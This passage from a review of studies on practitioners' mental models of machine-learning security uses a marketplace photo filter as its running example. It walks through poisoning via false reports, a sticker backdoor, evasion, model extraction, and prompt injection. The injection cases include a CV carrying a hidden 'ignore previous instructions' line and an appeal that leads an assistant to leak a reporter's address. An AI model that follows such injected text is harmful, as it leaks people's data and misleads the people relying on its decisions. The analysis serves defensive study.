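These measures give some protection, and practitioners who don't realise this may remove it by accident. A marketplace that sees checking reports as a customer service expense might automate the checks to save money, without knowing that they were its main defence against poisoning.

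Some participants had deliberately defended their models. P15 said their company couldn't make much use of generated text "because of potential adversarial behavior". P10 relied on monitoring and vigilance, and thought these could never be fully automated. At the other extreme, P18 said, "we do not really protect the machine learning part". Elsewhere in the interview, P18 said the countermeasures were "all in the API" and had to check the documentation to see what they were.

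A variant of the same belief is that the security team will protect the models. P08, a data scientist and manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues, worked with sensitive financial data, and clients could send inputs to the trained models and receive the outputs. P08 said, "In terms of security, I think we are covered", because the security team would be the first line of defence. Yet P08 also described that team as relatively isolated and said they had never worked on a project together.

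Mink and colleagues call P08's confidence misguided, because a dishonest client could use ordinary queries to extract information about the training data. They didn't test P08's models, and some models leak more than others. But P08 had no good reason to be confident, since a team that has never worked with the data scientists is unlikely to know what the models' answers reveal.

A security team may also have no procedure for such a case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that established incident response covers data leaks and privacy breaches fairly well but largely leaves out model theft, attacks on a model's integrity and manipulated inputs, with no clear way to detect them, trace them or repair the damage. However, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* finds that many of its 32 incidents happened because organisations had neglected established security and privacy practices.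 P08's security team may well have prevented incidents of that kind.

### Testing would reveal a weakness

Practitioners work as if their tests would expose a vulnerability to attack, but few say so outright, and no study has counted how many believe it. In the study by Mink and colleagues, nearly all participants tested their models before release, but only one had proactively tested for attacks.

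Most practitioners relied on standard performance measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. For the marketplace's filter, precision is the share of blocked photos that were really forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden photos that the filter blocked. All three are averages over test photos that nobody chose in order to fool the model.

To see what such an average leaves out, suppose the marketplace tests two versions of its filter on 1,000 photos of knives. Each version blocks 970 of them, so both score 97%. The engineers then make 20 copies of each photo, changing the angle, lighting or background. This time they count a knife as blocked only if the filter blocks the original and all 20 copies.

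| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Knives blocked in the original photo | 970 | 970 |
| Knives blocked in the original and all 20 copies | 900 | 50 |
| Share of knives that a seller can get past the filter by choosing the best photo | 10% | 95% |

The ordinary test can't tell these two filters apart. In symbols, let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker can make, including no change at all. Ordinary accuracy is the share of photos *x* with correct label *y* for which

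*f*(*x*) = *y*,

while accuracy against an attacker is the share for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* in Δ.

The second condition includes the first, so ordinary accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack. If a model scores 97%, the attacker can succeed with at least 3% of these knives, but the score doesn't show whether the attacker can also succeed with the rest.

A seller can also get past a 97% filter through persistence alone. If every new photo of a knife had an independent 3% chance of getting through, a seller who uploaded 100 of them would have a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that recognises a knife in one photo will probably recognise it in a similar one, which lowers the seller's chances, but the seller can also improve them by learning from the scores.

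Some participants did more than calculate averages. P05, a data scientist, asked colleagues to try any input and told them, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". This is closer to an attack than any standard measure is, and colleagues may well find the simple tricks that an ordinary user would find. But every model fails on some inputs, so finding one failure doesn't show how easily an attacker could produce the failure they want.

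Other teams tested edge cases such as negative numbers, very large numbers, unusual formats and complicated sentences. These tests are meant to catch accidental failures, and a model that passes them all may still misjudge a photo whose pixels someone has adjusted using the model's gradients. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues named three free tools for testing models against such attacks, but none of the participants in Mink and colleagues' study knew of or used ready-made tools for defending a model.

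Trying to break a model also can't reveal every kind of weakness, because some attacks don't make the model give wrong answers. Someone who uses membership inference wants correct answers. So does a competitor who copies the marketplace's filter, which means the model can pass every test of its answers and still be easy to copy.

None of the 21 participants reported monitoring their models for attacks after release. Some didn't monitor them at all. Others tracked accuracy or waited for clients to complain about errors. One engineer's team compared current data with data from a month earlier to see whether it had changed.

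Mink and colleagues think such checks could reveal poisoning that noticeably harms a model, or attacks that require many queries, though only after some damage. The checks are less likely to reveal evasion. If the marketplace receives 100,000 photos a week and the knife seller gets 20 past the filter, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, and neither the seller nor a customer who wanted a knife will report the error.

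Google and Anthropic found the extraction campaigns because they were looking for them. Anthropic uses programs that search its traffic for patterns typical of distillation, such as many accounts sending variations of the same prompt. Checking one account at a time would often not be enough. The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, and one network mixed its extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers.

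## Why do practitioners describe a whole workflow and not one model?

Standard tests and most academic papers on attacks deal with one model at a time, but many practitioners describe a whole workflow when asked about their work. Bieringer and colleagues reported this in 2022 as the second main finding of their whiteboard study. Of their 15 participants, 11 presented their project as a sequence or flow, six described several models or pipelines, and five placed the pipeline in a larger project. Twelve included components the researchers had not expected, such as databases and a data capture step.

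Some of these counts are weaker evidence than others. The interviewers asked, "What kind of pipeline do you currently apply", and a pipeline is a sequence of steps, so it is unsurprising that 11 people answered with a sequence. The researchers expected basic steps such as data collection, training and testing, so a participant could be counted among the 12 just by adding a database.

The participants who went beyond the question, by describing several pipelines or the project around them, are more informative. Five did one and six did the other, but Bieringer and colleagues don't say how many did both. The number who took the wider view is therefore between six, if the smaller group was entirely within the larger, and 11, if the groups didn't overlap, which is 40% to 73% of the sample.

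Practitioners' work probably explains part of the difference from research. Someone who studies evasion at a university can download a public data set and a trained model, and doesn't have to think about sellers, appeals or servers. A practitioner has to deliver a product, and the model is useless to customers without the parts around it. P6, who worked in business intelligence, said the company's pipeline "forks into a number of different directions" and its components interact. P6's sketch has arrows both within and between models.

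### Four drawings

P18, who worked in healthcare, drew the sketch closest to a single pipeline, a chain of components connected by arrows. P18 marked the most important component with a red star but did not add any attacks.

P11's sketch includes the step where the company captures its data. P11 wrote attack names on the board and drew arrows from them to the parts they would affect, using red before reading the researchers' descriptions and blue afterwards.

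P16, a colleague of P6, drew the entire workflow of their company's application. After reading about attacks, P16 added red for evasion, purple for reverse engineering (using a model's outputs to work out how it is built) and blue for membership inference. Purple rectangles mark the input and output, where an attack could start, and red and blue arrows show how attacks would continue from there.

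P10, the cybersecurity worker who had found fraudsters exploiting gaps in AI systems, marked the important components in blue and possible starting points for attacks in red. The sketch also has the label "Retrospective Security, a.k.a. breach detection", which means finding out afterwards that somebody got in. In Bieringer and colleagues' descriptions, none of the other three sketches includes attack detection.

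### Marking a point or drawing a path

The boxes in these drawings are structural components, and the arrows are functional ones. Bieringer and colleagues found that participants could say precisely where each attack would start, and that their answers overlapped a good deal. Most pointed to the model, the pipeline's input or the environment in which the model runs. P10's red marks, for example, show where an attacker might begin but not what would happen next.

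P1, who worked in human resources, showed how a "data injection attack" would proceed by drawing three red arrows, one after another, that led from component to component. P1 did something similar for every attack the interviewers described. This surprised the researchers, who had not expected practitioners to draw an attack with a starting point and a target.

An attack's path through the workflow can also clarify an ambiguous phrase. "Data injection" could mean poisoning, but P1 also described evasion as "injecting malicious data" to make the model predict the wrong things. An engineer who hears only the phrase doesn't know whether to protect the training data or the inputs of the finished model. The attack is poisoning if the arrows pass through the training step, and evasion if they run from the interface straight to the model.

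P1 drew the path but didn't worry about it. P1 could hardly imagine what an attacker might gain and left machine learning security to other teams.

Participants drew fewer defences than attacks, and mostly attached each defence to a single component. Two participants described defences that work between components. P14 drew an arrow from a box labelled "CPU" at the end of the pipeline back to "raw data" at the beginning, to show how the system collects uncertain cases for retraining. P7's video surveillance company had secured the link that carries footage from cameras and on-site computers. "This can only go out, never go in," P7 said, adding that nothing on the internet could connect to the server.

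P7's rule defends well against intruders because it controls who may open a connection, but it doesn't control what the footage shows. If someone walks past a camera in a shirt with a pattern that confuses the model, that footage travels along the permitted route like any other. An attacker would often use the same arrow in a drawing that carries legitimate data.

A small calculation shows how much a person leaves out by marking only points. The marketplace's pipeline has five steps, from collecting reported photos to deployment, so there are five places to mark. But an attack can also enter at one step and take effect at a later one, and five steps in a row form

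5 × 4 / 2 = 10

such pairs. Someone who marks all five points has still not considered any of the ten.

### What the wide view reveals and what it blurs

Researchers who study poisoning often assume that an attacker controls some share of the training data, such as 1%, and then measure the damage. Explaining how the attacker gained that control requires looking at the workflow.

False reports are one way to attack the marketplace's filter, and the appeals desk could be another. Suppose the staff who hear appeals save their decisions in the report database, and the engineers give these decisions extra weight as training labels because a person made them. A seller who talks a clerk into overturning a block would then add a trusted label to the training data. A threat model that covers only the filter would miss this route.

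Looking at the whole workflow also shows how harm can spread between models. If the pricing model learns from listings that the filter allowed, a group that poisons the filter also changes the pricing model's training data. Bieringer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study attacks in entire pipelines and workflows, because the usual focus on one model is of limited use in practice.

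But the number of possible paths grows much faster than the number of boxes. With *n* components in which data flows only forwards, there are up to

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs of an entry point and a later effect. Five components have ten, and 15 components have 105. Many of these pairs have no connection in a real system, but someone still has to find out which ones do.

A person with such a system in mind might understandably give up on listing threats. "It's like everywhere," said P19, who worked in cybersecurity. P19 had attended lectures on both machine learning and security, so a lack of education doesn't explain the answer. It may even be accurate for a system with dozens of ways in, but it is too vague to act on. If an engineer at the marketplace says that false reports become training labels, the company can do something about it, such as checking more reports.

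Practitioners who take a wide view can still be specific. Bieringer and colleagues treat technical detail separately from scope. Some of their participants explained a system almost at the level of code while others stayed general, and the difference didn't depend on how much they knew. P11's sketch includes both the capture of data and the Python modules the company used. P14 spoke of deploying models "on several kinds of hardware architectures" and also of a training technique that makes a model less sensitive to an attacker's changes. P4's description was both narrow and short on detail, naming just four steps ("data", "training", "testing" and "visualization").

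### Boxes that belong to other teams

The interviews by Mink and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because participants often knew little about the parts of the pipeline that other people ran. A data scientist who summarised clients' contracts wasn't sure whether the data engineers did anything about security. An engineer who collected data for a defence contractor said the team "wouldn't know too much about" what others would develop with the data. Another engineer said, "We also don't know what other teams are doing."

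Several participants nevertheless considered their data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client, though they did not know how anyone had protected it. The same data scientist said, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train."

Practitioners had few chances to learn more about security. One engineer's company held lunchtime talks where people presented their work to other teams, but the engineer said there had never been one on security.

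Mink and colleagues use backdoors to explain why this isolation is dangerous. An attacker plants a backdoor while a company collects data, but its effect appears only once the model is in use. The example of the knife seller with the green sticker shows what each team would see.

Suppose the marketplace receives 8,000 reports a week, and 60 of them falsely claim that the filter should have allowed a photo with the sticker. Staff check one report in 25. The engineers train on nine tenths of the reported photos and test on the rest.

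| Team | What the team sees | Why it doesn't raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | About two of the 60 reports | Staff see a forbidden item, reject the report and move on, as they do every day |
| Data engineers | About 58 photos with labels | The files are intact and no label is missing |
| Model developers | Test results as good as last week's | Around six of the held-back photos have the sticker and the false label, so the test counts the backdoor's answers as correct |
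| Operators of the upload page | Knife photos that the filter confidently allows | Allowed photos look like ordinary business, and the seller doesn't complain |

The attack works even though every team does its job properly. It also slightly raises the model's test score, because a model that has learned the trick gives the "right" answer on the six photos.

Customer service staff have the best clue because they have seen two forbidden items with a green sticker. The developers could use it to search the training data for other photos with stickers. But the staff have no reason to mention a sticker unless they know reports become training labels, and the developers can't ask about rejected reports they have never heard of. A drawing of the whole workflow would help, provided people from both teams had seen it.

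### Company size, role or the drawing task?

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A participant can draw a box for another team's work knowing only that the work exists. Bieringer and colleagues didn't check how much participants knew about what went on inside each box. The data scientist who summarised contracts could have drawn a box labelled "client data" with an arrow to "training" without knowing whether anyone had checked that data.

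Even so, the samples differ in ways that probably affected the results. Participants in the whiteboard study worked at small companies, where the person who trains the model may also have set up the database. About half were managers, whose job is to keep track of the whole project. Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers, nearly all with technical job titles, who worked on systems for organisations such as a bank, a postal service and a defence intelligence agency. A client may hire a freelancer for a single step without explaining the others.

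Company size can't be the whole explanation, because colleagues in the whiteboard study sometimes gave different pictures. P3, P18 and P20 all worked at the same healthcare company, but P3 drew a step for data capture, P20 drew a database, and P18 drew the simple chain with the red star. P4 and P19 were also colleagues, yet P4's picture had four short steps and P19's had threats everywhere. P6 and P16 worked together and both described a whole workflow, but they may just have had the same system in mind. Bieringer et al. don't say which coworkers were describing the same project.

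Role is harder to assess because the published table of participants gives each person's field and education but not their position. Readers therefore can't check whether the managers drew more of the workflow.

The interviews also encouraged different answers. Before the drawing task, Bieringer and colleagues asked who else was involved in the project and what those people did. They then told participants to draw the topics "and relationships between them", which encouraged them to draw arrows. Mink and colleagues had no drawing task. They asked how teams were structured and who was responsible for what, which naturally brings up colleagues the participant never talks to.

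The whiteboard study's method therefore partly explains why participants took a wide view. But at least six people described several pipelines or a larger project, which the interviewers hadn't asked for.

### Systems with language models

More recent interviews at a much larger company suggest that working at a small firm is not the only reason practitioners describe whole systems. Many of the 35 IBM developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* described layered systems made up of several models, tools and agents. A simpler explanation may be the kind of product they build. An agent is a language model that can use tools and act through them, so it is hard to describe one without describing what it is connected to. One developer, who had built a system with several agents, said that this meant "multiple points of failure".

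In the same interviews, practitioners also described the isolation that Mink and colleagues found. Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited control over risks in parts that other teams had built or that they considered outside their job. One described "a multi-agent system built by different teams and aggregated", where it was hard to tell who was responsible when an action failed. Another developer knew that their agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

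The IBM developers also made diagrams, but of risks rather than systems. A bow-tie diagram has a risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Participants then add measures that block a cause or soften a consequence. For the marketplace, the risk might be that the filter allows a knife listing. False reports would be a cause, and checking reports would be the measure against it. The sale of the knife would be a consequence, which staff could prevent by removing listings quickly. Such a diagram makes people connect causes with effects, as P1 did with red arrows. But it covers only one risk and doesn't show which component an attacker would touch.

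In interviews with Thurner and colleagues, security staff drew their ideal workflow as a flowchart. Some who already used a language model at work drew their current workflow instead. Where necessary, the interviewer asked what went into each step that used a language model and what should come out. Because the task was to draw a workflow, the drawings can't show that these people would have described a whole workflow on their own.

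When discussing their drawings, most participants attributed failures to something outside the model. One manager's language model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The manager blamed the model's lack of information about the company's routines. About half of the participants gave similar explanations for unreliable answers, and some doubted that their own organisations could supply the right data.

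They may be right about the backups, but people who look mainly at a model's surroundings may overlook what the model itself has learned. One security chief dismissed bias, saying that a "technical system is not biased" unless someone builds the bias in. However, a language model can pick up bias from its training data without anyone intending it. Thurner and colleagues warn that their participants, who were experts in security operations and not in language models, may have misjudged the causes of some failures.

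Participants' answers also depended on the kind of system they had in mind. They mentioned the difficulty of connecting different systems only when discussing tools with a language model built in, not when discussing chatbots they typed questions into by hand. This fits the IBM interviews and suggests that people describe more of the surrounding system when the model is integrated into it.

Some researchers have moved closer to the practitioners' view. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) analyses a healthcare assistant as a complete system, with a web application, a platform for patient records, outside tools, the language model, and a program that plans the steps and passes data between the parts. It follows the data across trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language model systems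 in real use, considers how a system's purpose and design affect its security, and which phase of development each defence belongs to.

Security specialists already have a standard way to draw such systems. As Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, explain, a data-flow diagram has four kinds of element:

- external entities, such as the marketplace's sellers and shoppers
- processes, such as training and the filter itself
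- data stores, such as the report database
- data flows, which connect the other three

The first three kinds are structural components and the flows are functional ones, so a diagram in this format includes both parts of a mental model. Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to use these diagrams for applications that contain language models. They expect the many drawing styles and companies' own terminology to cause some trouble.

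A shared format would make P19's "everywhere" easier to break down, because a team could examine each flow. But a diagram can show only what the person drawing it knows. If the marketplace's customer service staff drew it, the reports would flow from shoppers and sellers into the database and might well stop there. The flow from the database to training, which the sticker attack depends on, would appear only if someone from the modelling team added it.

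## Is it a mistake to treat the two kinds of security as one?

A complete drawing of the marketplace would include both the report button and the password to the company's storage, because an attacker could use either. Bieringer and colleagues did not settle whether companies should, in practice, handle attacks on models differently from conventional attacks. If the same team and plan can deal with both, it may not matter much that practitioners mix them up.

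### The argument for keeping them apart

The marketplace's login doesn't stop a seller with a valid account from uploading a disguised knife, and the company can't close its upload page to strangers because its business depends on their uploads.

The company could instead put a second filter in front of the model to reject manipulated photos, much as a firewall rejects suspicious traffic. But Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a filter that reliably spotted disguised knives would be about as hard to build as a model that disguised knives couldn't fool.

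Patching doesn't carry over well to machine learning either. If the upload page crashes whenever someone sends an oversized file, a programmer can add a check that stops oversized files from causing that crash again. But no line of code in the photo filter makes it allow a knife at an angle. The engineers can retrain the model on the photos that got through, but this changes many of its learned numbers at once, and they can't be sure which other photos will get through afterwards.

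Making a model harder to fool can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Someone at the marketplace therefore has to decide how many harmless photos to block to catch more knives, and a network administrator is poorly placed to decide that. Encrypting the report database doesn't require this decision, because it doesn't make the verdicts less accurate.

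A company that treats the two kinds of security as one may give both to the people who manage firewalls and passwords. They could do a careful audit, find no problems, and report that the model is safe, even though nobody had tried to fool or copy it.

### Three cases from industry

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best case for treating the two kinds of security as one in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that a model is one component of a larger system, that attackers choose whatever is cheap and works, and that a threat model should cover the whole system and include costs. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton and based its argument partly on three case studies.

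The first is Facebook's defence against spam. Research papers typically assume that one classifier examines a post and immediately tells the spammer its verdict. Facebook has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them:

1. Automation: is a script or bot doing this?
2. Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer, for example in how fast it acts?
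4. Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the first three layers "mostly boil down to well-known cybersecurity practices", some of which may not need machine learning. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Against such a system, the knife seller on the marketplace, who watched a score fall from 0.91 to 0.46, would have much less information.

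This is good evidence that conventional measures can make evasion harder. But the people who described the defence include an employee of the company, and they give no figures for how much spam gets through.

The second case is the study of phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues summarise in their taxonomy. The researchers searched a commercial detector's logs from July 2022 for pages imitating the 40 most targeted web domains. The detector had marked 9,174 of these pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots and stopped about halfway, once they had 100 possible adversarial examples.

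They then worked out what each attacker had done. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left the name out. Some pages combined several tricks. Many of these tricks prevent software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that any of the attackers computed gradients, though they concede that only the attackers know for certain.

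The sample may also have missed the best attacks, because it contained only pages the detector was unsure about and excluded any that it confidently accepted. The study is therefore stronger evidence that simple tricks are common than that sophisticated ones are rare.

The third case is a contest from 2021. Over 42 days, contestants tried to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability of phishing. A probability below 0.1 counted as a success. Four teams achieved all 70 possible successes:

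| Place | Queries | What is known about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, who made their last submission on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Led the contest for a time with only a few hundred queries |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had planned to copy the detectors first, which takes many queries. When they saw how few queries the leaders had used, they relied instead on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the winning attack took the least effort. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that it also took two experts the full six weeks, although the winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did.

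The contest also shows the limits of a cap on queries, a measure any security team could introduce. A cap strict enough to stop the fourth team might not have affected the winners, who needed fewer than five queries per success.

### One list of risks

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, on adversarial examples. Since many attacks that are more common already get past detection, Berlin asked, "why prioritize this one?" To answer, a company has to compare attacks on models with everything else that might go wrong.

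A simple version of the comparison is to pay for a defence if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*D*,

where *c* is the cost of the defence, *D* is the damage from a successful attack, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of one without and with the defence. Suppose that either a stolen model or a poisoned one would cost the marketplace €200,000. A second login factor costs €2,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%, which is worth €4,000. Checking more reports costs €20,000 and reduces the chance of poisoning from 30% to 10%, which is worth €40,000. Both are worth buying, but the more expensive one brings the larger gain. A company with two separate lists, or with only the conventional one, might never find this out.

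This is a good reason to plan for both kinds of attack together, but not to believe that an attacker must break in. The phishers changed their own web pages, the contestants edited pages they had been given, and a spammer on Facebook can post through an account. None of these attacks requires breaking into the company's servers, and an attacker may be attacking the model even without computing gradients.

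### How often can outsiders reach a model?

Whether an attacker has to break in depends on what the company leaves open. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports answers from 271 practitioners, collected between April and July 2023, about who could access the parts of an AI system they worked on.

| What third parties could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
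| Send inputs and see outputs, but nothing else | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Send inputs only | 7.4% |
| Other combinations | 9.6% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

Among respondents who gave complete answers, 44% were in the first group and 34% in the second. The belief that outsiders "would have to break in" is reasonable for the fully closed systems, but for systems in the first group it is wrong about evasion, model extraction and membership inference. Some systems in the first group, however, allowed too few queries for many published attacks. Just under 16% of all respondents said outsiders could send fewer than 100 queries, and about as many said there was no limit.

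The belief is more often right about poisoning. Among respondents, 71.6% said third parties had no access to the training data, and only 6.6% said the data was public. But at least 42% of those with closed training data had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from them. An attacker may be able to change a public web page before the company collects it, without access to the company's storage. Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) also took models from third parties and trained them further, and these models can already contain backdoors.

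These figures may understate how exposed the systems were. The researchers grouped clients with employees when defining access levels, so a system that only paying customers can query may have counted as closed. They also note that respondents could report only the channels they knew about. An engineer at the marketplace who didn't know that reports become training labels would have said that outsiders had no access to the training data.

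Neither knowledge of security nor knowledge of attacks on AI correlated with how much access respondents' companies gave. The researchers suggest that the business model or type of application may matter more. If so, many closed systems are closed for reasons unrelated to attacks, and a correct belief about one of them becomes false once someone adds a public interface.

### Prompt injection

Language models make the two kinds of security harder to separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It has no firm separation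 between instructions and data, so it may follow the hidden line.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the system but writes something that the system will read. The harm can go beyond a wrong score. Suppose the marketplace adds an assistant that reads sellers' appeals, looks up accounts and writes replies. In an appeal, a seller hides a request for the name and address of whoever reported the photo. The assistant has permission to read the report database, so it finds the address and puts it in the reply. This is a data breach, even though nobody stole a password or broke into the database.

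Flaws like this have turned up in commercial software. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, part of a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and problems). Another GitLab flaw, which GCVE published in October 2026, could have let a logged-in user slip text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands in other people's names.

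### Does the old boundary still fit?

For the attacks in the earlier interview studies, the attacker's route, the weakness and the remedy usually all belonged to the same kind of security. Extracting a model, for example, fell under one kind, and stealing its file fell under the other.

With prompt injection, the two kinds of security are no longer separate. The seller's appeal is a permitted input, and the attack exploits how a language model processes text, so it belongs to adversarial machine learning (AML). But the harm is an ordinary data breach, and one of the best protections is access control, which limits what the assistant can read.

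A practitioner who answers a question about prompt injection by talking about access tokens may understand the attack very well. When P20 mentioned "which keys we use" in connection with evasion, Bieringer and colleagues reasonably took it as a sign that P20 was mixing the two kinds of security. The same words about an AI agent could refer to the keys the agent holds, which determine how much damage a successful injection can do.

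Even for older systems, the boundary was less clear than the studies suggest. Vassilev and colleagues count control of source code, including third-party libraries, among the capabilities of an attacker in AML, and say attackers can use it to create backdoors in models. P11's worry about "somewhat wicked" Python modules partly fits that definition.

Current official taxonomies differ in how they separate AML from conventional security. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack as AML if it exploits the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so they include prompt injection even when the attacker's aim is to make an email assistant forward private messages. Bieringer and colleagues had counted "data breach" as a conventional security code.

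MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, includes prompt injection in its general list of software and hardware weaknesses, as *CWE-1427*. People can assign this number to real vulnerabilities, and a single flaw can also have the number of a conventional weakness. In November 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed such a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon tool for programming with AI agents. If an agent running on certain models repeated an attacker's text to the user, the text could run commands in the user's development environment. The record classifies the flaw as both prompt injection and operating system command injection, a long-established software weakness.

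NIST, which published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, also has a plan that treats AI security as part of general cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's existing framework to AI. Cuthill hopes it will help organisations "augment what they are already doing", according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025). The same article quotes a security company criticising the draft for lacking guidance on systems in which one AI directs another.

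NIST defines the attacks separately but treats them together when managing them. These approaches are compatible, just as a hospital can distinguish viruses from bacteria and still have one infection control team. Vassilev and colleagues also say that studies of real vulnerabilities favour addressing the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage.

### A familiar name for a different problem

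Treating the two as one is dangerous when people assume that a familiar remedy will work. David C has noticed that many security professionals think prompt injection is like SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which someone types a database command into a field such as a search box. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete remedy.

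Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested 847 prompt injections on seven language models. Three layers of defence reduced the share that succeeded from 73.2% to 8.7%. The models date from 2023, so these aren't current rates, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. But the remaining 8.7% illustrates how a partial remedy differs from a complete one. If every attempt had an independent 8.7% chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

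1 − 0.913²⁰ ≈ 84%.

Software updates can still help. GitLab and Amazon fixed the flaws in their products. An update can stop a model's answer from triggering a harmful action, for example by displaying the answer as plain text so that nothing in it can run, but the model may remain as easy to mislead as before. MITRE D3FEND's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an experimental page in a catalogue of defences, doesn't link the weakness to any defensive technique.

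David C therefore recommends designing the rest of the system on the assumption that someone will mislead the model. One simple rule, from an online discussion, is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. While the marketplace's assistant reads a seller's appeal, it could then look up only what the seller is allowed to see. The hidden line might still mislead the assistant, but the assistant could not find the address.

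This rule protects the address but not the decision on the appeal. If the assistant's job is to recommend whether to unblock a photo, a hidden line can push it towards the wrong recommendation even if the assistant has no extra privileges. A hidden line can also make the recruiter's model give a bad candidate a high score, even if the model has access only to the CV. The company has to either have someone check those decisions or accept that some will be wrong.

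### Mixed categories and false beliefs

It does little harm if an engineer calls every attack "hacking", or can't say whether prompt injection belongs to adversarial machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the word "adversarial" confused practitioners because in security "everything is adversarial". An engineer with no interest in the terminology may still know that strangers' reports become training labels and that someone should check them.

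False beliefs about what protects against what are more serious, and people can hold them even if they keep the categories apart:

| Belief | When it is right | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "An attacker would have to break in" | Only trusted people or devices supply the inputs and the training data | Evasion, extraction and membership inference through a public interface; poisoning through public data |
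| "Our login keeps attackers out" | No attacker can get an account | Attacks by customers and other account holders |
| "The update fixed prompt injection" | The attacker depends on the route that the update closed | Other ways to use the same weakness in the model |
| "The model has hardly any permissions" | The attacker wants data or actions that the model can't reach | Wrong scores, verdicts and recommendations |
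| "We tested the model against attacks" | The attacker works through the model | Theft of the model file and flaws in other software |

A specialist in adversarial machine learning could make the mistake of assuming that protecting the model protects the whole system. *LLM in the Middle* describes a flaw in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Making the language model harder to fool would not have prevented that leak.

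## What shapes a practitioner's picture, and what changes it?

Studies give different answers about whether practitioners with more training or experience picture attacks more accurately. Bieringer and colleagues saw no strong link between what participants had studied and what they knew about attacks on models. Boenisch and colleagues found that awareness rose with years of work in machine learning but not with academic education. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people who reported prior knowledge, especially of adversarial machine learning (AML), were more concerned about individual attacks. Kakkad and colleagues report that concern is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

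Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Awareness means having heard of an attack, understanding means knowing how it works, and concern means considering it a danger. An engineer at the marketplace may have heard of model extraction and worry about it, but think a competitor would need a password to do it. A colleague may understand extraction and not worry, because the company replaces its model every week.

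| Study | Background | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | Lectures, seminars and self-study | Understanding, judged from remarks in interviews |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Level of degree, years in machine learning | Awareness: familiarity with listed attacks and defences |
| Grosse and colleagues | Self-reported knowledge | Concern: ratings of each attack |
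| Kakkad and colleagues | Experience and education in three fields | How relevant people thought security was to machine learning |

### Degrees, courses and years on the job

The studies also measured education differently. Boenisch and colleagues compared levels of degree, while the other teams asked about particular subjects. Of Boenisch and colleagues' 83 respondents, 80 had at least a bachelor's, and the level of degree made no difference (*p* = 0.83). This is unsurprising, since a master's degree in statistics may not include any lectures on security. The level of a degree can therefore have no effect on awareness even if a course on AML has a large one.

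Practitioners with more years in machine learning tended to have higher awareness scores, but the link was modest. The correlation was 0.36 (corrected *p* = 0.005), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.54. Squaring the correlation gives 0.13, so years of experience account for about 13% of the variation in people's ranks.

Some of that may come from how Boenisch and colleagues built the score. They started with four attacks and 14 defences and kept the 13 items that varied together most closely. The defences included access control and ensemble learning (combining several models), which people often use for reasons unrelated to attacks. Someone with ten years of experience has had more time to come across such methods, and may score higher without knowing more about attackers.

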